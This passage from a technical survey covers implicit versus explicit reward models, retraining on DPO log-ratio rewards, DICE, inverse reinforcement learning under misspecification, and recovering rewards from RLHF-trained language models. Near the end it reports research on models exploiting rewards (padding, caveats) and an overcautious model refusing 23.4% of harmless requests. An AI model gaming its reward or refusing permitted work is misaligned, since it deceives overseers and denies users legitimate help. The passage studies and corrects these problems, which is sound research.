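They tested two further explanations for the gap with Llama-3.1-8B. An explicit model uses only the last hidden state, while an implicit one uses the states before every token, so they trained an explicit model on the average of the response's hidden states. They also trained an implicit model without a reference model. Neither change removed the gap, and neither did other learning rates or values of $\beta$.

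### Larger models, reasoning judges and demonstrations

None of the trained pairs in these two studies had more than 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues' results show no clear trend with size. The average loss on other sources was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B. A larger language model's hidden states might reflect meaning better, which would help the explicit model, but it might also give words with similar meanings similar rows in $U$, which would help the implicit one.

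The Yes/No judges in Razin and colleagues' experiments answered without writing out any reasoning first. Zhou and Li tested larger language models as judges by prompting them to rank all four answers at once. Qwen3-235B ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly, almost the same as the best 8-billion-parameter explicit model. But when Zhou and Li rephrased the prompt twice without changing the request, Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the explicit model. So a judge that relies on the meaning of an answer can still be sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

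The controlled comparisons also cover only rewards learned from preferences. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes token probabilities as the preferred response in a DPO pair does, so the surface-token argument should also apply to rewards extracted from those models. It is unclear how much this matters after pretraining on trillions of words, because few words are new to the model by then. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 61.3%, above the DPO model and just below the explicit Tulu model, but it came from a different language model with different training.

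Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, and leave reward models that score intermediate steps to future work.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. On unseen UltraFeedback pairs, the average reward gap between two responses was 1.01 standard deviations for Razin and colleagues' explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues had earlier proved that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a policy's responses all get similar rewards. An implicit reward could therefore be a weaker training signal even where it ranks responses equally well.

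## When training again on the recovered reward helps

A reward that ranks answers well can still be useless for further training the policy it came from. Under the usual KL penalty, a policy already maximizes the reward given by its own log-ratio, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. To get a better policy, engineers have to change the penalty, change the reward or add new labels.

### Why training returns the same policy

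Take any policy $\pi$, compute its reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and train a new policy $q$ on that reward with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ towards the same reference. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

For any reward $r$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$. Substituting the log-ratio for $r$ gives

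$$q^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}.$$

When $\lambda=\beta$, the exponent is 1 and the reference cancels, so $q^\star=\pi$.

In the two-response example for DPO, the reference policy was (0.5, 0.5) and the trained policy was (0.8, 0.2). With $\beta=1$, the rewards are 0.47 and −0.92. Always giving the first response yields a reward of 0.47 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −0.22. The trained policy has an average reward of 0.19 and an equal penalty, so its total is zero, the highest any policy can reach.

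The proof does not depend on $\pi$'s training method, so it applies to bad policies as well as good ones. It also holds token by token.

### Changing the penalty or the reference

Halving the penalty makes the exponent 2. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which turns (0.8, 0.2) into about (0.94, 0.06). This policy is more concentrated, but it contains no new information about what people want. With unlimited preference data, DPO would have produced this policy directly at half the original $\beta$, because it would have fitted the same reward with a log-ratio twice as large.

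Engineers can also keep the penalty at strength $\beta$ but apply it to departures from the trained policy instead of the original reference. The best policy is then $\pi$ multiplied by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and rescaled, which again gives (0.94, 0.06). The log-odds of the first answer go from 0 under the reference to 1.39 after the first training and 2.77 after the second, so the second training raises them by the same amount as the first.

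This extrapolation also happens when the reward compares a final model with an earlier checkpoint, as in Dense-Path REINFORCE, and the penalty holds the policy near the final model. It helps if the earlier training was improving the model but stopped too soon. If that training instead lowered a correct answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, training again on the reward would lower it to 0.31.

*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a short list of candidate responses. Because the list is short, the method can compute the improved probabilities exactly and train the policy to match them, without reinforcement learning. The rewards come from a separate reward model, so the self-consistency proof does not apply. In a preliminary test with a 410-million-parameter model, the method ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO, which had no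 separate reward model.

An extrapolated policy can also help collect data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse PILAF, a scheme for sampling pairs of responses to label. For some pairs, it draws one response from a policy proportional to $\pi^{1+\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}$, which lies beyond the current policy, and the other from one proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}$, which lies between the current policy and the reference. They prove that the DPO gradient on such pairs approximates the gradient of the true reward minus the KL penalty. The approximation gets worse as the rewards grow or as the current policy fits them less well. Here the implicit reward only helps decide which pairs to label, and the new information comes from the labels.

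Sampling from the policy can also train it on states that the data never covered. The proof still applies there, because $\pi$ is optimal for its log-ratio in those states too. Sampling these states helps if something else has also changed, such as the temperature in Coherent Soft Imitation Learning or the answer checker's new marks in PRIME.

### DICE

A policy trained with DPO can also label new pairs by itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) that putting DPO's reward back into the original objective returns the same policy, but their method, DICE, changes the reference policy in each round. The latest policy generates 16 responses to every prompt, and the algorithm scores each response by the log-ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the previous one. The highest-scoring response becomes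 the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the latest policy on these pairs, with a penalty for diverging from the policy at the start of the round.

The new labels always mark the response with the higher implicit reward as preferred, so training on them pushes the policy harder than the reward alone would justify. If the labels instead followed Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from that reward, the best policy after each round would be the extrapolated one.

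An example with three answers shows how this could help. Before DPO, a good answer and a bad one each have a probability of 0.1, and a second bad answer, which is not in the preference data, has 0.8. DPO changes these to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The policy still usually gives the second bad answer, but that answer's log-ratio is close to zero, while the good answer's is clearly positive. One extrapolation step therefore raises the good answer to 0.34 and lowers the second bad one to 0.65. In a related argument for sampling from the current policy, Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that DPO can reduce its loss on a fixed pair to zero by making the rejected response very unlikely, without affecting other bad responses that the policy favours. Their argument assumes correct labels, which the implicit reward does not guarantee.

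The experiments started from Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, both of which other groups had already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2. The prompted judge is the model itself, asked to score each response from 0 to 5.

| Further training | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
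|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| DPO on the original pairs, two rounds | 5.0 | 21.0 | 1.9 | 24.0 |
| Pairs from the prompted judge, two rounds | 14.1 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 28.0 |
| DICE, one round | 19.0 | 25.1 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7 | 27.6 | 18.5 | 39.1 |
| DICE, three rounds | 14.0 | 20.6 | – | – |

Two rounds of DICE raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.0 points for Zephyr and 9.4 for Llama, with no new human or external labels. But much of the gain in Zephyr's first round came from a correction for length. Without it, the preferred responses in the new pairs averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract $\alpha$ times a response's length from its reward and search for the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference closest to zero. At $\alpha=0.023$ the difference was −21 characters.

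With only self-labelled pairs, one round of training raised Zephyr's score from 12.7% to 13.3% without the length correction and to 18.9% with it. Doubling $\alpha$ shortened the average response from 2,109 to 876 characters and lowered the score to 14.4%. The correction adds the judgement that longer responses should not win more often, which the log-ratio did not contain, so the policy no longer trains on its own reward alone. The correction also suits a benchmark that corrects for length. When the training data included original preference pairs, the correction raised the length-controlled score from 15.9% to 19.0% but lowered the raw win rate from 19.1% to 17.7%.

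DICE keeps the original pairs in its training data to limit the effect of errors in the implicit reward. The best proportion was half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. Leaving them out lowered the best AlpacaEval scores to 18.9% for Zephyr and 26.9% for Llama, so most of DICE's gain does not depend on them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. Most tests on unseen text gave the opposite result. One reason may be that the pairs came from DICE's own training set, which contains only the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward ranked highest and lowest, so the test used the pairs that the implicit reward scored furthest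 apart.

Reinforcement learning on the implicit reward helped much less than DICE. With PPO, Zephyr's length-controlled score rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, and its raw win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that more tuning might improve this result.

The third round of DICE undid most of the progress from earlier rounds. With training on the prompted judge's labels, scores also fell from the second round to the third. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed. They report that other methods without an outside reward model also stop improving after about three rounds, counting the initial DPO training.

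Repeated extrapolation can cause a decline of this kind even if every round works as intended. Suppose the first DPO training raises the probability of a good answer from 50% to 60% and that of a nonsensical one from 0.1% to 0.3%. The nonsensical answer now has the highest log-ratio, although the policy almost never gives it. Over three ideal extrapolation steps, the good answer rises to 69%, 76% and 79%. Over the next three it falls to 76%, 64% and 44%, and by then the nonsensical answer has reached 54%. The early gains therefore don't show that the reward is accurate enough for more rounds. DICE's reward also changes each round. In the third round, it measures what the policy learned in the second, mostly from its own labels.

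### A separate reward learned from the same data

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training an explicit reward model first often produces a better policy than DPO does from the same preferences. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own samples add no human judgements.

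Training a policy directly on preferences and training it on a separately learned reward provably give the same policy if optimisation is exact, there is no reference policy, and the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that are log-probabilities under some available policy. Both routes then minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions, so the learned reward is the log-probability of the directly trained policy. By the self-consistency argument, optimising a policy for that reward gives the same policy again. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the best possible solution to the DPO loss to be among the available policies.

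Their experiments nearly meet these conditions but give a different result. Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. Both routes used DPO, so a difference in training algorithm can't explain the result.

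With GPT-4o as the judge, policies from the two-stage route led by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate across different amounts of preference data. Further training with the explicit reward model also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the same comparisons. Running DPO for twice as long did not close the gap.

Swamy and colleagues examine five existing or possible explanations and conclude that none accounts for the whole gap:

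- **Samples from the current policy are more informative.** Their labels still come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they cannot add information about preferences.
- **DPO controls departures from the reference policy less well.** Both routes used the same form of penalty. Earlier work had also found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.
- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier.** Adding prompts nearly tripled the training set for the two-stage route but barely improved the policy.
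- **Explicit reward models make better use of varied data.** When all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, a round with the explicit reward model still improved the DPO policy. However, two-stage training from the fine-tuned model only matched DPO in this test, so varied data may explain part of the gap.
- **Explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text.** They did, but they also fitted held-out comparisons from the original source better, and that difference needs an explanation of its own.

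Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, for example, a learner given preferences between routes may be able to learn the reward just by seeing that routes reaching the exit beat all the others. To learn a policy directly, it needs comparisons that show which way to turn at every junction. If training needs fewer examples to find simple reward functions than complex ones, the first stage will settle on a simple reward. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

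This difference remains even though rewards and policies correspond one to one. Taking the logarithm of a policy gives a soft Q-function, but turning a reward into a policy requires planning over all the tokens that could follow. The log-probabilities that DPO adjusts already include the result of that planning, so they can be much more complicated than the reward.

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on two tasks where it predicts no advantage for the two-stage route. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan. Another round of training with an explicit reward model improved the DPO policy by about one point at most. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Scoring a summary then requires knowing that person's text, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra round gave no improvement on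 this task. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of the same size.

These results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries also give a policy less opportunity to drift into unfamiliar text. A reward model that receives only the post has no information about which words the human summary used, so its labels would probably be poor under ROUGE-L whatever the reason for its usual advantage.

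Razin and colleagues' finding only partly conflicts with this account. They ask why implicit rewards rank unseen answers less accurately, while Swamy and colleagues mainly ask why two-stage training gives better policies. They conflict where Swamy and colleagues also attribute the lower ranking accuracy to the difficulty of learning a policy. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment counts against that explanation, because the implicit reward model could evaluate routes that it could not generate.

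The two accounts also make different predictions for very short answers. Razin and colleagues prove that implicit and explicit rewards can generalise differently even when every answer is a single token. Swamy and colleagues' account treats rewards and policies as equally complicated in that case. Their two-word experiment measured policy quality, so comparing how accurately implicit and explicit reward models rank two-word summaries would test this more directly.

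### When either model is too limited

Shi and colleagues work out what happens when a model cannot represent what it has to learn. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the results are:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Which route gives the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both are equally good |
| Yes | No | The two-stage route, or a tie |
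| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either, depending on which reward is more accurate |

In the second row, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the available policy that scores highest on it. DPO instead finds the available policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest reward. If neither model is adequate but the two can represent the same rewards, both methods give equally good policies, which agrees with the equivalence Swamy and colleagues prove.

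A gap can appear with limited data even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues study answers of two tokens, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The best policy's first choice also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow, and that can depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, an estimator designed to find a few relevant features has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ for the reward. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The proof relies on that estimator and does not extend to longer answers, so it shows that a gap is possible but not how large it is for a real language model.

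They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The two-stage route did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, as the second row predicts. DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model, though in this test it trained on newly sampled and labelled pairs. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the explicit reward was more accurate than DPO's implicit one, especially with fewer pairs.

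### Simple rewards or simple demonstrators

The argument from simple rewards also applies to demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question, although many others might also be correct. The learner has to give a correct answer to each new question, but not necessarily the one the demonstrator would give.

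One possible assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set $\Pi$. Maximum likelihood, the method behind SFT, then works well. With $m$ demonstrations from a demonstrator who is always correct, the learned policy's error rate is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/m$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. But this assumes a lot about the demonstrator's habits, such as which of a million equivalent proofs a particular student would write.

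Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a limited set of rewards, $\mathcal{R}$. When the demonstrator is always correct, this is a weaker assumption than limiting the set of policies. Any limited set of policies gives a set of rewards that is no larger, in which each reward accepts exactly the answers that one policy might give. But a limited set of rewards does not imply a limited set of policies, because even a single reward that accepts many answers is compatible with an enormous number of ways to choose among them.

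Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question, another rule accepts 10, and the two share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. If the learner considers only one policy per rule, which chooses uniformly among the accepted answers, the demonstrated answer has likelihood 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the other. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule and is right only 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees. Considering every policy that chooses among the accepted answers fixes this problem but creates another. If one rule accepts only "0" and another accepts "0" and "1", demonstrations that always give "0" fit both, so maximum likelihood may answer "1" to new questions.

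Training again on a log-ratio from such a policy would not correct the mistake, because the policy is already optimal for that reward under the original penalty.

Joshi and colleagues' learner does not commit to one rule. It gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and answers each question with whatever the largest total weight of rules accepts. After seeing the demonstration, it updates the weights:

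- A rule that rejects the demonstrated answer gets a weight of zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer has its weight doubled.
- A rule that accepts both answers keeps its weight.

In both examples, the learner gives the answer that the two rules share and is always right.

The total weight never rises. The rules whose weights double all accept the demonstration and reject the learner's answer. Before doubling, their combined weight is at most that of the rules that do the opposite, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. Those opposite rules drop to zero, so the weight lost is at least the weight gained. The true rule always accepts the demonstration, so its weight doubles each time the learner is wrong. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The learner therefore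 makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, which is 9 for 1,000 candidate rules. An ordinary majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$.

Joshi and colleagues use this result to show that the error rate on new questions drawn from the same source is of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, regardless of how many answers are possible. A version with gentler updates allows for demonstrators who are sometimes wrong, but its shortfall relative to the demonstrator shrinks more slowly, at worst in proportion to $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$.

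This learner neither copies the demonstrator nor identifies the true reward. It alternates between rewards and answers, as maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL do, but it has to store a weight for every candidate reward, which is impossible when the candidates are neural networks. The guarantee would also be too weak to be of much use for them. A reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the bound would allow 32 billion mistakes.

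## What the recovered reward says about goals

Joshi and colleagues' learner can answer correctly without identifying the rule that makes its demonstrator's answers correct, which is enough for copying a skill. But some researchers want a recovered reward to show what a person prefers or what a trained model is pursuing, and a reward that only reproduces the behaviour may not show this correctly. Both separate inverse reinforcement learning and implicit rewards rely on an assumption about how choices follow from preferences, and any error in that assumption carries over into the reward.

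### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose a confusing sign leads a driver to take exit A 70% of the time, although the driver wants exit B. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the log-probability reward is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ higher for A than for B. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the same difference. Preference data can also favour mistakes. If labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wrong answer a reward 0.85 higher, whether the reward is a log-ratio or a separate network.

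*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward into a policy, so it includes the person's biases as well as their skill. If an observer knows the policy $\pi$, any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits it. Without limits on the planner, every reward fits $\pi$, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. Watching the person in more environments resolves some of the shaping ambiguity, but it may not resolve the ambiguity between reward and planner.

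Someone might hope to find the true pair by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and give three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
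- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

If a planner and reward together fit the policy $\pi$, a short program can produce $\pi$ by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three pairs needs only a little more code than $\pi$, so all three are close to the simplest possible. We can also reverse the sign of the true reward and add a step to the planner that reverses it back. This barely changes the pair's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

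The second pair resembles the log-probability reward, which also gives the most reward to whatever the policy does most often. Under either reward, the observed policy is the best one according to the assumed planner, so nothing the person does counts as a systematic mistake.

"Short" depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume one that can express these simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the three degenerate ones, but they leave this as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture holds, simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the true one. Even without it, simplicity can't single out the true pair, because no pair can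 be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The choice of planner also affects how an observer interprets manipulation. If an advertisement persuades people to buy something, their purchases fit a planner-reward pair in which they rationally pursue a reward for owning it, but also fit one in which the advertisement overrides their judgement.

### How wrong the assumed model can be

In practice, researchers assume a planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how wrong that assumption can be before the recovered reward misleads, even with unlimited data. They compare the soft-optimal agent used throughout the earlier sections with an agent that always acts optimally and a "Boltzmann-rational" agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\beta}$, where $Q^\star$ is the ordinary value of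 taking an action and then acting optimally, without an entropy bonus.

| Assumed agent | When the reward still has the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the best action in each state is always the most likely | If only the temperature is wrong |
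| Soft-optimal | No simple condition known | If only the temperature is wrong |

With the Boltzmann-rational model, the recovered reward will still have the right optimal policies whether people choose the best action 51% or 99% of the time, and whatever the reason for their errors. This guarantee doesn't cover the driver at the confusing sign, because the mistake there is more common than the right choice.

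Soft-optimal agents are harder to characterise because they also value having options later. Suppose action L ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, while action R leads to a choice between two actions that both earn nothing. L earns more reward, but with $\beta=1$ the entropy of the later choice adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the value of R, so the agent takes R 55% of the time.

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount or transitions. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a nearly correct discount does not guarantee nearly correct policies, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. They measure errors by STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. The distance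 can reach about 0.5 however small the mistake in the discount or the transitions.

Shaping is sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if it uses the person's actual discount. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.99 can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus $k\,(0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$, for any number $k$. If the person's discount is really 0.98, the addition equals harmless shaping plus $0.01k\,\Phi(s')$. At $k=1{,}000$, the leftover term is $10\,\Phi(s')$, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

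Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can move the recovered reward almost the maximum STARC distance. If exit B is better than exit A by 0.001, a soft-optimal driver with $\beta=1$ takes B 50.025% of the time. If B is worse by 0.001, the driver takes it 49.975% of the time. Telling these drivers apart would take millions of observations, and a mistake reverses the ranking of the exits. But choosing the wrong exit lowers the driver's reward by only 0.001. STARC distance doesn't depend on the size of rewards, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss of reward.

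These theorems describe worst cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these cases, as long as the restriction still allows the true reward. A preference for small rewards, like IQ-Learn's, would rule out the example with $k=1{,}000$.

If the expert is soft-optimal, the log-ratio avoids the discount problem in the original environment, because its formula contains neither a discount nor transitions. Predicting what the expert would do in a new environment still requires the right discount.

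### Stating the errors openly

Every solution to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem adds what they call normative assumptions, which are information that behaviour alone does not contain. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

In the driver's case, a separate pipeline could model the sign's effect as a bias $b$, so that the log-odds of taking A are $r_A-r_B+b$. The driver's choices determine only this sum, which is 0.85. If we also know that drivers with no preference between the exits take A 90% of the time, then $b=\log 9\approx2.20$ and $r_A-r_B\approx-1.35$, so the driver prefers B despite choosing A more often.

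An implicit reward can make the same correction if we use the behaviour of the drivers without a preference as the reference policy. The log-ratios are then $\log(0.7/0.9)\approx-0.25$ for A and $\log(0.3/0.1)\approx1.10$ for B, which again differ by 1.35 in B's favour. Correcting for a fixed habit in each state therefore doesn't require a separate pipeline.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to handle this way. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is open may drive towards it. A separate pipeline can compute what such a driver would do under each candidate reward and keep the rewards that make the recorded route likely. The log-ratio instead rewards driving towards the closed bridge. IQ-Learn's formula could use the next states the driver expects, but only if someone knows what the driver believes.

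When the reward is obvious, a person's beliefs can sometimes be learned from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The server's choices then reveal their beliefs, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses the more general approach of learning how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the reward is known. Applying the result to a new task assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes there.

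Goals are also harder to infer from people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy disappears over time. In general, an observer can infer only which action the learner prefers in each state, not how the others compare. Assuming Boltzmann rationality bounds the error in the whole reward, but it also assumes that the learner already knows the exact value of every action.

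A separate pipeline has an advantage when researchers have a better model of human error and data to support it, because the planner is a distinct part that they can inspect and replace. Training a second network alone does not provide this advantage. The usual language-model pipeline still uses the Bradley–Terry model, as DPO does, and most of the IRL methods in the earlier sections assume a soft-optimal expert.

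### Recovering the reward behind a toxicity-trained model

With a language model, researchers can choose the training reward and check whether IRL recovers it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated non-toxic outputs from the trained model as expert behaviour and toxic outputs from the earlier model as inferior. For the recovered reward, they trained a linear layer on a language model's frozen hidden states to score the expert outputs higher than the inferior ones by a margin.

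The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. In the detailed results, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Training on these rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward. On a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the smaller model's toxicity probability fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original training. The larger model's fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% after the original training.

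Sorting the outputs by toxicity gives the algorithm much of the information it is meant to recover. If the trained model had also learned to write shorter sentences or avoid certain topics, this procedure would not test for it. Both recovered rewards also matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the original reward. A faithful reconstruction should have reproduced the classifier's mistakes, so some of the accuracy probably came from the sorting. Accuracy still depended on the quality of the trained model and fell to about 50% when Joselowitz and colleagues applied the method to a badly trained 70-million-parameter model.

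Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the 60 reward functions from one run, one recovered after each pass of training. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave non-toxic text large rewards. The researchers consider this variety useful because it offers several interpretations of the model's training. For responses to one prompt, however, a function that penalises toxic text and one that rewards non-toxic text can differ by only a constant, which the model's behaviour can't determine.

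### Comparing a model before and after RLHF

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward without first sorting the responses. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (C-IRL), collects one response to each prompt from a model after RLHF and four from the same model before it. A new network $R$ scores all five and learns to identify the response from the later model, using

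$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is from the later model})=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The best possible score is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{after}}/\pi_{\mathrm{before}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. C-IRL therefore uses sampled text to estimate this log-ratio, which anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute directly.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81–0.89 and agreed on 84–88% of pairs. They then trained the original model again in several ways and had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with the RLHF model's.

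| Training of the original model | True reward | Wins against the RLHF model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 18.2 |
| SFT on the RLHF model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on C-IRL's reward | 4.41 | 48.1 |
| DPO, with the RLHF model's responses preferred | 4.52 | 49.6 |
| RLHF model itself | 4.55 | 50.0 |

DPO recovered the behaviour slightly better than C-IRL, without a separate reward network. Beigi and colleagues do not report how well the log-ratio between the two original models correlates with the true reward. That comparison would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in C-IRL's network and how much from RLHF not fully optimising its reward.

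C-IRL has two practical advantages over reading the log-ratio. It needs only text from the two models, so an auditor could use it without access to their probabilities. It also produces a network that researchers can break down into features. PARED does something similar with features that people name in advance. Beigi and colleagues instead learn the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The recovered reward is then approximately a sum of contributions from individual features.

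To find features that the policy exploits, Beigi and colleagues start with roughly 100 to 500 responses known to have earned undeserved reward. They flag any feature that adds at least two standard deviations more to the reward on these responses than it usually does. For a model that had learned to write too much, the method flagged 22 features, including repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model it flagged 19, mostly stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged features' total contribution identified exploitative responses better than the original reward or simple rules did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86–0.91 compared with 0.58–0.79.

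Training with a penalty on the flagged features reduced the overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method is therefore useful for correcting a known problem. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to finding unexpected problems, because someone must first supply examples of the exploit.

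The log-ratio and C-IRL's reward, like Nuti and colleagues' relative reward, omit whatever the two models share, including any harmful tendency the model had before RLHF and kept afterward.

### Prediction without an inner reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) aims to verify which goals a language model is optimising. It infers a probability distribution over rewards, tracks how the distribution narrows with more evidence, and tests the result by using it for fine-tuning. This reports uncertainty better than a single reward would. But the probabilities depend on the assumed link between reward and behaviour, so the distribution could narrow around the wrong reward. Successful fine-tuning shows that a reward can produce similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that the original model contains that reward.

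Suppose, for example, that a lookup table stores the probability of each exit at every junction, and a program picks exits with those probabilities. An observer can calculate a log-ratio reward that predicts the probabilities exactly. Yet the program never computes a reward, compares outcomes or plans a route, and it keeps using the same table if the roads change.

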